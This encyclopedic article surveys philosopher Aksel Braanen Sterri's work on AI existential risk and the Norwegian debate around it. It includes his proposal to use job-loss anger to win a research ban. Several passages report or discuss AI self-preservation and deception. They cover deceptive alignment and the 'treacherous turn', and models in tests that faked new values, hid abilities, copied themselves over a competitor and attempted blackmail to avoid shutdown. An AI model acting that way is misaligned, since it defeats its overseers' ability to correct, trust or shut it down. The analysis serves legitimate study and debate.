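# Aksel Braanen Sterri's columns and other writing on AI and the long-term future

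## Who Sterri is and what AI researchers warned of in 2023

Aksel Braanen Sterri (born 1987) is a Norwegian philosopher, political scientist and newspaper commentator. He is head of research at Langsikt, an Oslo think tank for long-term policy, and writes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI; in Norwegian "kunstig intelligens", or KI), among other things. The most serious of these risks is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sterri came to the subject from party politics, journalism and applied ethics. The public debate about it took shape in the spring of 2023, when researchers and technology executives signed two warnings.

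### From party politics to philosophy

Sterri studied political science at the University of Oslo, earning a bachelor's degree in 2009 and a master's in 2012 with a thesis on the welfare state and happiness. His 2022 CV also lists a year as full-time head of the university's student council, which represented 28,000 students. In 2012 and 2013 he worked as a trainee and analyst for the Norwegian Labour Party and ran a think tank called Progressiv. He then spent two years as a political adviser and editor at Store norske leksikon, a Norwegian encyclopedia. In 2014 he published a book on how Labour could again become the people's party.

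Sterri then worked for the newspaper Dagbladet. According to his CV, he was a full-time columnist and editorial writer there from 2015 to 2017, edited the opinion page in 2016, and wrote a monthly column from 2017 to 2021. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where he was later a guest researcher, describes him as a former columnist and opinion page editor in "Norway's second-biggest newspaper", without naming it.

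Sterri's CV lists no post or column at Aftenposten, another Oslo daily. Since it does list his monthly column in Dagbladet, it would probably also have listed a similar arrangement with Aftenposten before 2022. There is no firm evidence that he has become a regular columnist there since then, so "contributor" is the safer description.

Sterri wrote his doctorate in philosophy at Oslo between 2017 and 2021. His thesis, *The Ethics of Delicate Deals*, is about what we owe to people who take part in sensitive market transactions. In related articles from the same period, he argued that states should buy kidneys and that a ban on sex selection in India is unjustified. He also wrote a prize-winning book on assisted dying with the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2025 article in which the two argue that Norway should legalise the practice. Much of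 this work opposes prohibitions, yet he has since looked for a political route to a lasting ban on dangerous AI research.

In 2021 he began a three-year postdoctoral project at OsloMet, a university in Oslo, on how people and states should respond to the spread of infectious disease. He spent the first year at Oxford, as a junior research fellow at Linacre College and a guest of the Uehiro Centre, and 2022–23 at Harvard's Department of Government. AI was an early side interest. He had taught technology ethics at Harvard in 2019, and in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published "AI and the Transition Paradox" on the Uehiro Centre's blog. He also lectured at Oxford that year on "AI, Work, and Power". Judging by the lecture's title, labour and politics drew him to the subject at least as much as extinction did.

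By the autumn of 2023, AI had become more central to his work. In *Bærekraftig maskinlæring* ("Sustainable machine learning"), the slides for a talk at the research institute SINTEF, Sterri (2023) introduced himself as a postdoctoral researcher at OsloMet and "fagsjef", or head of research, at the newly started Senter for langsiktig politikk. He listed his fields as the ethics of AI and various forms of AI risk. The centre is now called Langsikt. The CV of one of its advisers (Raabe, 2025) gives both names, as "Langsikt (Centre for Long-Term Policy)", and the company behind it still has the original name. *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview from the Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE), describes Langsikt as independent and names Eirik Mofoss, an engineer, as its managing director.

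Sterri appears to hold the same post today. A May 2026 copy of Funnelfeedr's business directory entry, *Senter for langsiktig politikk AS*, dates the company to 2023 and lists him as "fagsjef". Such directories can be out of date, so this is decent but not conclusive evidence. His work at Langsikt is not limited to AI. *Media & Impact*, a co-author's web page, includes a 2024 report they wrote together on animal welfare in Norwegian fish farming. He has also continued to work in academic philosophy. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a journal paper he wrote with Peder Skjelbred, gives his affiliation as the University of Oslo, although this does not settle whether he holds a paid position there.

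### Why some researchers think AI could threaten humanity

The argument begins with the capability of superintelligence, the usual word for AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay from January 2026, describes a system that thinks faster than people, predicts and plans better, carries out its plans more efficiently, and outperforms whole companies and societies as well as individuals. Such a system could take control of the decisions that shape civilisation. It would need to have a goal and be better than people at getting things done, but it would not need to be conscious or hate anyone.

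The next difficulty is what the system aims at. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line. They repeatedly adjust it so that it produces more of the behaviour that earns a high score from human raters or an automatic test. The score is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. An assistant that earns points for pleasing users may learn to be helpful or to flatter them. Researchers call the effort to close the gap between what engineers want and what the system learns "alignment". A small gap is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could do harm on a very large scale in a system that acts on its own for long periods with access to money, computers and laboratories.

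Ordinarily people would notice the fault and repair it, as they do with other machines. The argument departs most from common experience in its reason for thinking this might fail. A system with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called it plausible that AI smarter than humans would also be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. Suppose such a system has picked up a goal its makers never intended, and can foresee that they would retrain it if they found out. Its best course is to behave well for as long as they can stop it.

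Sterri and Skjelbred give weight to this possibility. They write that the dangerous models may be "deceptively aligned" until they are powerful enough to act otherwise, and then make what the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called a "treacherous turn". They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, for the view that there may be no fire alarm, meaning a smaller accident that shows everyone the danger while there is still time.

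If that is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, because a safe system and a deceptive one would give the same results. Critics can fairly reply that a theory that predicts good behaviour from dangerous machines is hard to refute. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI systems would be skilled at deception from the start. Weaker systems might well try it first and do it clumsily. Developers would then catch some of them, and people would learn a good deal from gradual release. Sterri and Skjelbred allow for this when they suggest that releasing very capable models all at once is arguably riskier than deploying and testing them step by step.

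### Why the worry does not depend on longtermism

People often associate concern about AI with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in today's decisions. The two are linked because, if humanity could last for millions of years, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) applied longtermism to politics in *Longtermist political philosophy*. They argued that the standard case for it is more robust for institutions than for individual action, and that those who build or shape institutions should treat the value of the long-term future as a key moral priority. Such ideas fit the work of a think tank for long-term policy.

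But people can object to being killed by AI without caring about the distant future. If AI caused a catastrophe within a few decades, most of the victims would be people who are alive now or their children. With eight billion people on earth today, a one per cent chance of everyone dying amounts to about eighty million expected deaths. Governments spend heavily to avert much smaller dangers on ordinary moral grounds. For someone who cares only about the living, the main question is whether the probability is really that high, which depends on machines and institutions rather than on the moral standing of the unborn.

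Longtermism matters more in deciding how much to give up to reduce the risk. If a fifty-year halt to AI research would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, a longtermist who counts every future generation would probably accept the delay. Someone who counts only people now alive would weigh that small reduction against the diseases AI might have cured in the meantime, and could easily reject the delay. Sterri and Skjelbred take it as given that an existential catastrophe for humans should be avoided. They leave the wider moral question open and do not rest their own case on longtermism.

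### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, including Elon Musk. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the letter's reference to "profound risks to society and humanity". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a report for the *New York Times*, quoted its description of a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" and noted that few people from the leading laboratories had signed.

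The second warning came on 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit. Its single sentence of 22 words called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", and put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed when the statement appeared. More than 350 people signed in all.

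| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Request | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction |
| Signers at publication or soon after | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |
| Leading laboratories | Few signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

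The difference in support has a lot to do with what people were signing. The letter asked the laboratories to give up half a year of work. The statement deliberately committed them to nothing in particular. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that listing thirty possible measures would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger and the remedy, and to show that more than a handful of people in the field were worried. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many leading researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously, but little evidence of how likely they thought it was or what they wanted governments to do. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had made their own proposals, including an international body modelled on the agency that monitors nuclear energy.

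Many critics thought the discussion was misdirected. Roose reported that some considered the technology too immature to pose an existential threat and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. In a tweet that Goudarzi quoted, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused "the AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from what they were already doing, and listed data theft, wasteful energy use, the spread of bias and the pollution of the information people rely on. Goudarzi herself asked why companies would keep improving a product that frightened them so much.

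Bender's charge about motive fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Executives invite suspicion when they warn of a far-off catastrophe while selling the product, especially if the warning makes no demands and so commits them to nothing. Hinton, however, had left Google the same month, he said, to speak more freely. The pause letter is less likely to have been a distraction on the industry's behalf, since it asked the industry to stop and few people at the leading laboratories signed it. The signers' motives also have no bearing on whether the argument about unintended goals is sound. The objection still holds as a point about attention, because legislators have limited time, and work on extinction takes time away from data theft unless the same rules can address both.

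### The warnings in 2026

The warnings have since become more urgent. On 13 September 2026, Kræmer and Rønning (2026) reported in *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga*, for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, that the heads of several of the largest AI companies wanted development to slow down, and that Norwegian experts supported them. In *Kan KI utslette oss?*, for the technology site Digi.no, Resvoll (2026) spoke to experts in Norway who doubted that a "Terminator" future was close but also warned of autonomous systems getting out of control.

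The objection about present harms is also still made in Norway. Mímir Kristjánsson, a member of parliament for the socialist party Rødt, raised it in *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen* ("The race towards the apocalypse"), a column in the left-wing daily Klassekampen (Kristjánsson, 2026). He told readers to forget the doomsday prophecies because AI was already damaging the world. He had been reading about two Anthropic employees. Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the big American companies of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI would kill all of humanity before 2030 at more than ten per cent.

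Bender had suspected the companies of raising a false alarm. Kristjánsson accepts that they may be sincere, but finds it remarkable that they do so little in response, since anyone who believed in such odds ought to stop. His economic explanation is that the companies are racing each other and their Chinese rivals, investors have bet enormous sums on the outcome, and a slowdown would, he thinks, burst the bubble.

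## The newspaper columns and the replies to them

Searches under Sterri's name found no newspaper article by him about AI and no published reply to one. They covered Aftenposten and Langsikt, but did not separately cover Morgenbladet, Dagens Næringsliv, Minerva, VG, Dagbladet or NVA, the national archive where Norwegian researchers register their newspaper articles. Sterri used to write a monthly column and now works at a think tank, so he has probably published something on the subject, and the searches may well have missed it. Without the articles, we can't tell how he presented the 2023 warnings to newspaper readers or whether he has since changed his mind. His paper with Skjelbred, on using anger over lost jobs to win a ban on dangerous AI, is a better guide to his views.

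Other Norwegian writers' views are easier to trace. There is no evidence that any of the writers below were answering Sterri, but several of their objections apply to arguments he has made.

### Whether AI deserves its name

In a 2023 essay in Aftenposten, Bjørn Stærk called AI an old field with a misleading name. He wrote that the field as a whole had been a disappointment because its products had never come close to the "intelligence" in its name, though he granted that its ideas had been useful in ordinary software for decades. A technology lecturer quotes this passage and makes a similar case in *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026), a Nord universitet blog post on the need for precision in the AI debate.

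The lecturer objects to using the word "AI" for spell-checkers, spam filters, electricity price forecasts and chatbots alike. If a university forbids examiners to "use AI" when grading, a literal reading could rule out almost any digital tool. Vague language also leads to poor regulation, since copyright in generated text and safety in medical diagnosis are different problems. The lecturer wants the strictest requirements where mistakes can injure people.

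This is good advice for legislators, but it does little to weaken the 2023 warnings. The pause letter was only about systems more powerful than GPT-4. The lecturer also treats machines that make choices outside their programming as science fiction, and thinks such stories distract people from the damage commercial technology is doing to their judgement and to democracy. But a system that picked up an unintended goal in training could act on it without going outside its programming.

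Stærk's verdict on the field was also easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. On 19 November 2026, Wold (2026) warned in *Trygg KI*, an opinion piece for the research site Forskersonen, that AI was speeding up its own development. He wrote that, by a leading company's own account, the effect was now large enough to cross that company's safety threshold. He was almost certainly referring to Anthropic, which had announced this nine days earlier in an amended securities filing. His wording is a little too strong, because Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Even so, whatever one thinks of the field's name, "disappointment" no longer fits a field whose products help develop their successors.

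Bjørnar Tessem, a professor at the University of Bergen, made a different complaint about language in Dagens Næringsliv in the autumn of 2023. "Machines do not think; they compute", he wrote, according to the university's *Bjørnar Tessem in Dagens Næringsliv*. He thought it unfortunate that serious researchers attributed human qualities, good or bad, to AI systems. The lecturer at Nord also objects to such language on political grounds, because people who believe that computers think and act for themselves have less reason to hold a company like OpenAI responsible for what it sells.

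The point about responsibility is strong, and it applies to some of the vocabulary of AI risk. Sterri and Skjelbred's statement that a model may be "deceptively aligned" seems to describe a scheming person. But their claim is about behaviour and does not need the human comparison. The behaviour is no less likely if we describe what happens inside the machine as computation.

Consciousness is a similar case. Engh-Hellesvik (2026) argued in *Har økt kraftig*, an opinion piece published by ABC Nyheter, that AI does not need to be conscious to threaten critical infrastructure. He found it interesting to ask whether machines might one day develop consciousness or goals of their own, but did not think this should be the main worry for the Norwegian organisations that run such infrastructure. That seems right for a power company planning next year's security. But it would be a mistake to set both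 questions aside for the same reason, because only the question about goals matters to the argument about extinction.

### Who decides what AI is for

Sigbjørn Gjelsvik, then minister of local government, had said that Norway had an AI policy in place. Embla Helle Nerland replied in Aftenposten that the policy lacked clarity, according to Lund University's summary of her article. She asked for a policy that respected democracy and human rights and took account of how AI could worsen the effects of economic inequality, border controls and police surveillance, especially for vulnerable people. She also wanted it to cover AI's energy use and the emissions this may cause. In her view, society should first decide what future it wants and then fit the technology to it.

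Researchers at SINTEF also wrote about the direction of AI development, though with industry more in mind, in Aftenposten on 1 November 2023. An English version is available as SINTEF's *It's about time we looked into other aspects of AI* (2023). The government had promised a billion kroner for AI research over five years, and the researchers thought the direction of development mattered more than how much of this money went to developing technology. They wanted every branch of science to take part, and asked industry to contribute money and its knowledge of its own processes.

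The SINTEF researchers also wrote that AI would need to become "a lot smarter" to bring the benefits many people hoped for. Nerland's demands are compatible with a pause in training the most powerful models. The researchers' wish for smarter AI is harder to reconcile with a pause, unless "smarter" means systems built for particular industrial tasks rather than ever larger general models. Someone who fears superintelligence could support research on task-specific systems while opposing research on larger general models.

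### Whether the companies can stop

By the autumn of 2026, some critics on the left were writing about extinction and economic power together. In *KI kan bli historiens største forskjells-maskin* ("AI could become history's greatest inequality machine"), published in the magazine Agenda Magasin, Buer (2026) writes that many people expect political leaders to restrain AI before it is too late, because leaders managed to hold back during the nuclear arms race. She thinks these people overlook an essential difference. The nuclear race was about power and dominance, whereas AI, in her extreme wording, is about maximising profit and creating monopolies.

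The contrast is probably too sharp, since governments also want AI for the power it brings. The profit motive also doesn't always make restraint harder, because a state can fine a company or revoke its licence, which neither superpower could do to the other during the Cold War. But competing governments have a reason to be lenient with their own companies, so Buer's pessimism may be justified even if profit is only part of the explanation.

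Kristjánsson cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that investment in AI would come to nearly ten trillion kroner in 2026 alone. He also reports Hubinger's view that even Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence. His advice to forget the doomsday prophecies fits awkwardly with this account. If competition keeps companies from stopping even when they fear the result, governments have a reason to impose a limit on all of them at once, and people worried about extinction have been asking for that kind of limit.

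## The journal paper on job losses and a ban on dangerous AI

Sterri probably makes his most detailed argument about existential risk in *Automation and Its Discontents: Leveraging Automation to Safeguard Humanity*, a 2025 paper written with Skjelbred for the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They want a long-lasting, enforced international ban on research into the most advanced AI. They think anger over lost jobs could win such a ban, and that this is a better strategy than waiting for an AI accident to frighten governments into one. The idea of using accidents comes from an earlier article in the same journal, and they adopt much of its framework.

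### Four ways humanity might survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, and the paper describes four "survival stories" in which one of them is false. By survival, the philosophers mean getting through the next few thousand years without extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny.

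They also estimate the risk by giving each story a chance of success. The table uses the figures of one imagined forecaster, an "alignment fan". Each percentage is a story's chance of success if the stories above it have failed.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 10% | 90% |
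| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | 20% | 80% |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity | 50% | 50% |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | 40% | 60% |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the forecaster multiplies the figures in the last column, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6 per cent. By the same method, if campaigners raised the chance of a ban from 20 to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the forecaster's estimate of the risk would fall to 13.5 per cent.

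The method multiplies probabilities, so disagreements grow quickly. A forecaster who gives every story a 90 per cent chance ends up with a one in ten thousand risk of destruction, while one who gives every story 10 per cent ends up with a risk of about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist rates the chance of survival 6,561 times higher, but that ratio applies to the chance of destruction. The two chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 per cent, so the optimist's is about three times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Even someone who is 80 per cent sure of a plateau needs 75 per cent confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the total risk down to 5 per cent.

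These numbers are illustrations, and the totals depend on how many stories a forecaster counts. A fifth story with an even chance of success would halve every total. The philosopher Leonard Dung made the related point that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their published replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle but doubted that the method overestimates the risk by very much.

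### A ban, and the accidents that might bring it about

A cultural plateau is a future in which humanity survives because a lasting ban stops dangerous AI research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have in mind a ban that would hold for thousands of years. It might forbid anything stronger than present systems, though they expect that line to be fuzzy, or it might forbid all machine learning. Governments could enforce it by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, and by monitoring the scarce chips companies use to train large models. A taboo like the one against human cloning might also help.

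They see several obstacles. Most people do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, and AI has many tempting commercial uses. Even if every government and laboratory thought the research too dangerous, each would know that its rivals might continue and collect the rewards. And the more people build AI into their lives and economies, the harder it becomes to resist the next version.

An accident could remove some of these obstacles by convincing people of the danger and giving rival governments an obvious point to agree on. It would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to dismiss as a fault that engineers could fix. The philosophers cite precedents including the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island, after which they say no American nuclear plant was built from scratch. They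 admit that no one has banned cars, which kill over a million people a year, and that none of their precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years. The nuclear precedent has weakened because two new reactors entered service at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

If accidents can save humanity, preventing them has a hidden downside. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban. They do not conclude that people should let any given accident happen, because it would do harm and might barely change the chance of a ban.

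### Objections to relying on accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that preventing accidents could backfire by leaving the public complacent. They add that training models on human feedback, a safety technique, has arguably helped to make AI useful and commercially successful. They object to accident leveraging first on ethical grounds, doubting that it is permissible to greatly raise the risk of serious harm for a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They find no argument for doing so in the original article.

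Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to act once an accident has happened. This answers most of the charge, but in their original article they also suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies liable after an accident to rules that require a licence beforehand. They note that liability rules are less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who chose liability rules for that reason would be allowing accidents in the ordinary sense of the word.

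The practical objections are about how people would interpret an accident. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could call it a technical glitch and promise to fix it. If it nearly killed everyone, governments might act too late. To prompt action in time, an accident would have to fall somewhere in between. Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem is that there may be no serious warning at all if models are deceptive.

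There is some evidence against this last worry, because researchers do catch some deception early. Cappelen and colleagues describe tests in which advanced models schemed to replace a competitor's model with copies of themselves, pretended to accept new values, hid their abilities, and tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid a shutdown. But these tests harmed no one, and they did not lead to a ban. The more likely problem may be that too few people take the warnings seriously.

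### From lost jobs to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred's own plan depends on automation being rapid. They do not take a side in economists' disagreement about the long-run effect of AI on jobs and wages. They argue that rapid automation would cause heavy unemployment in any case, because people need time to find new jobs and even longer to retrain. Some may not try to retrain, since AI could take the next job before they are ready for it, which they call "anticipatory helplessness". Gradual automation would have a different political effect, because new kinds of work would appear, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers who lost their jobs might blame themselves for failing to keep up.

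Displaced workers would then have to become angry at AI. The historical model is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. But people who lose their jobs can also blame immigrants, foreign competitors or the government. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise part of this danger when they warn that unemployment might strengthen authoritarian movements, which would make international cooperation harder.

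Labour movements would organise the anger. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions to reach far more people than AI safety organisations, which they say consist of "a small elite". Employers' organisations and small businesses might join if AI threatened them with large losses. The plan also assumes that labour movements would coordinate across borders, and that workers in countries where AI arrived later would see what was coming and join.

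The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from a labour movement's demands to a ban on research. Workers could ask for retraining, income support, shorter hours or limits on what employers may do with AI, and a government could grant all of these without banning research. Sterri and Skjelbred think broad support could develop for freezing AI at a level where it threatens no more jobs, which would "incidentally" protect people from extinction. Yet they also argue that a ban on *using* AI would not be enough, because investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to weaken. Someone would therefore have to persuade workers to demand limits on research too. Sterri and Skjelbred leave this to "coalition builders" from the AI safety community, but do not show why unions would agree.

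The ban would then have to last, though perhaps not for thousands of years. In a footnote, Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary halts as bans if they give researchers time to make AI safe, and say that reliable alignment or control would be much more desirable than a blanket ban. A temporary ban would be politically easier, but its value would depend on what researchers achieve while it lasts. Sterri and Skjelbred see the risk that a labour movement distrustful of AI might want to stop alignment research too. They hope unions would learn to tell alignment research from work on more capable systems, so that safety could improve until governments could lift the ban.

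### Whether anyone should speed automation up

Since the plan needs a shock, policies that soften the shock work against it. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", Sterri and Skjelbred write. They say this might mean favouring faster automation in the short run, and opposing labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income.

They concede that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious", but think it better than exploiting accidents, because they argue that letting accidents happen is closer to terrorism. People generally accept automation even though it harms some workers, because it benefits almost everyone in the long run. On a standard view in business ethics, a firm may replace workers with machines whenever that is profitable, as long as it follows basic procedures such as giving notice.

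This defence suits an employer better than a campaigner. An employer who buys a machine wants cheaper production, and the workers' hardship is a side effect. A campaigner who opposes income support so that workers will suffer enough to revolt is using their hardship as a means. The campaigner also has less right to appeal to the technology's long-run benefits, because the campaign aims to stop it before most of them arrive. Organising workers against AI while supporting those who lose their jobs would be much easier to defend, although on Sterri and Skjelbred's theory it would produce less anger.

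They also consider whether mass unemployment would itself make a catastrophe more likely. Skilled people might become more willing to misuse AI, authoritarian governments might come to power, and international tension might raise the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics. They answer that slowing automation would be hard before workers felt threatened, and dangerous if it worked, because companies would build up stronger models during a temporary ban on deployment and then release them all at once. That is a good reason to be wary of such a ban, but it does not make mass unemployment any safer. They also think there is room to speed up automation, because businesses have so far been slow to adopt AI.

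The plan also has a problem with trust. Some members of the AI safety community would push automation forward while others organised workers against it. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the community could do both without the plan becoming public and failing as a result. Publishing the idea has made secrecy harder. A union that learned its new allies had opposed support for the unemployed would have good reason to break with them.

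Finally, AI might become dangerous before it displaces enough workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies have to keep releasing products to show investors evidence of future profits, so widespread automation should come before models that could threaten humanity. That was reasonable to expect in 2025, but the argument looks weaker now. Investors seem willing to pay a great deal in advance, judging by the investment estimate that Kristjánsson cited. Companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research, as Wold warned, without first replacing many workers elsewhere.

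### What Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied

The three philosophers answered *Automation and Its Discontents* in replies that Cappelen and colleagues published on 25 December 2025. The philosophers quote a sentence that is missing from the paper's published version, so they were probably responding to an earlier draft.

Cappelen and colleagues object on historical grounds that labour unrest usually delays automation without stopping it. They know of no good example of a permanent ban that came from such unrest, and the Luddites lost. Their closest exception is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. They trace that law to worries about automation, though its stated purpose is fire safety. Either way, a rule about petrol stations in one American state is far more limited than a worldwide ban on a technology that governments consider strategically important.

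They also doubt that unrest in one country would change policy in another. If European workers won a ban, the United States and China could carry on and gain a large lead in economic growth. Discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. The hope, expressed in the published paper, that labour movements would coordinate across borders does not answer this objection, especially as China does not permit independent trade unions. Workers might still help by pushing their own governments to negotiate, but the agreement would then depend on diplomacy as well as solidarity.

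Rapid automation could even make a ban harder to win. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI becomes harder to remove once businesses throughout the economy rely on it, and they do not know whether this would outweigh the extra public support. The objection is stronger against removing existing AI than against freezing it at its current level. Sterri and Skjelbred mainly want to stop research on more advanced systems, so businesses could keep the tools they already had, though they would probably still lobby for better ones.

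Cappelen and colleagues call the proposal "a very interesting hypothesis" and say the challenge is to find a way to test or model it. Philosophical argument can distinguish banning the use of AI from banning research, and compare the morality of exploiting accidents and exploiting unemployment, but it cannot establish whether people who lose their jobs to AI will blame AI, whether their unions will ask for limits on research, or whether governments will keep those limits once unemployment falls. To answer these questions, researchers would have to survey displaced workers and similar workers who kept their jobs, study what unions demand, and compare past attempts to ban technologies.

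### Jobs and the politics of a ban in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide some early evidence. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Job losses had become a national political issue, as Sterri and Skjelbred would predict, but they were only one complaint among several. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well, so the safety movement may need less help from labour than Sterri and Skjelbred suppose.

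The closest thing to the ban they want is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It targets the technology itself, whereas a bill written only to protect jobs might have regulated employers. Both sponsors have long supported organised labour, which fits the alliance that Sterri and Skjelbred describe but does not show that anger over jobs produced the bill. The libertarian magazine Reason said in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Cappelen and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in deciding which AI to ban. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill has not become law.

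Economic figures from the same autumn give little sign of the rapid displacement that the plan requires. If AI were quickly replacing workers, output per hour should have jumped, because firms would need less labour for the same production. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was only 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, with growth at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Workers do seem to be receiving a smaller share of income. The International Business Times reported that pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of national income in that quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But that share can fall for many reasons, and it does not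 measure how many people AI has put out of work.

Students may already be reacting to the job losses they expect. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Press coverage linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred allow that workers could mobilise before the worst job losses arrive, if they can see them coming. But students who choose another subject are adapting to AI, and people who can adapt have less reason to revolt.

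So politicians proposed a ban before there was mass unemployment. This is encouraging for Sterri and Skjelbred's aim, but it weakens their reason for letting workers suffer. If fear of future job losses, together with other worries about AI, is already enough to get a ban proposed in Congress, campaigners can support generous help for the unemployed and still ask for limits on research. Campaigners have yet to show that this pressure is strong enough to pass a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a ban would need President Trump's signature and would not bind China.

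## A talk on climate and proposals for Norwegian AI policy

Norway can tax, fund and regulate AI at home, though it cannot impose a worldwide ban on dangerous AI research. In September 2023, two years before his paper with Skjelbred, Sterri spoke at SINTEF about one issue for such policy, the ethics of sustainable machine learning. The think tank where he works has since published broader proposals, which give the institution's agreed position and may differ from his own views.

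### Four rules for machine learning

Sterri discussed two harms of machine learning. Producing the electricity for it can release greenhouse gases, which hurt people who neither sell nor use the service. The industry also uses scarce resources such as water and raw materials. He set these harms against the emissions that machine learning can cut elsewhere.

He put AI's share of the world's electricity use at about 0.2 per cent. He noted that if computing power kept growing explosively, AI might by 2030 need between 17 and 267 per cent of the electricity the world was using at the time of the talk. He treated this as one possibility, alongside slower growth and a sudden gain in efficiency. Even the low end now looks far too high. According to Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that all the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030.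 That is under 4 per cent of present electricity use.

Sterri tested four rules for deciding which uses of machine learning are acceptable. A hypothetical data centre illustrates how they differ. It has three customers, each responsible for 100 tonnes of emissions a year. One is a shipping company that plans better routes, saving 300 tonnes of emissions from its ships. The others are a hospital that looks for tumours in scans and an advertising agency that makes pictures.

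Under the first rule, climate neutrality, machine learning is acceptable only if its use as a whole adds nothing to emissions. The data centre passes because it emits 300 tonnes and saves 300. But the advertisements pass too, and Sterri objected that a useful project does not justify the emissions of a useless one. If the shipping company left, the hospital's work would fail along with the advertisements, although curing cancer is surely worth some emissions. The rule also does not account for the possibility that the hospital would emit more without the software.

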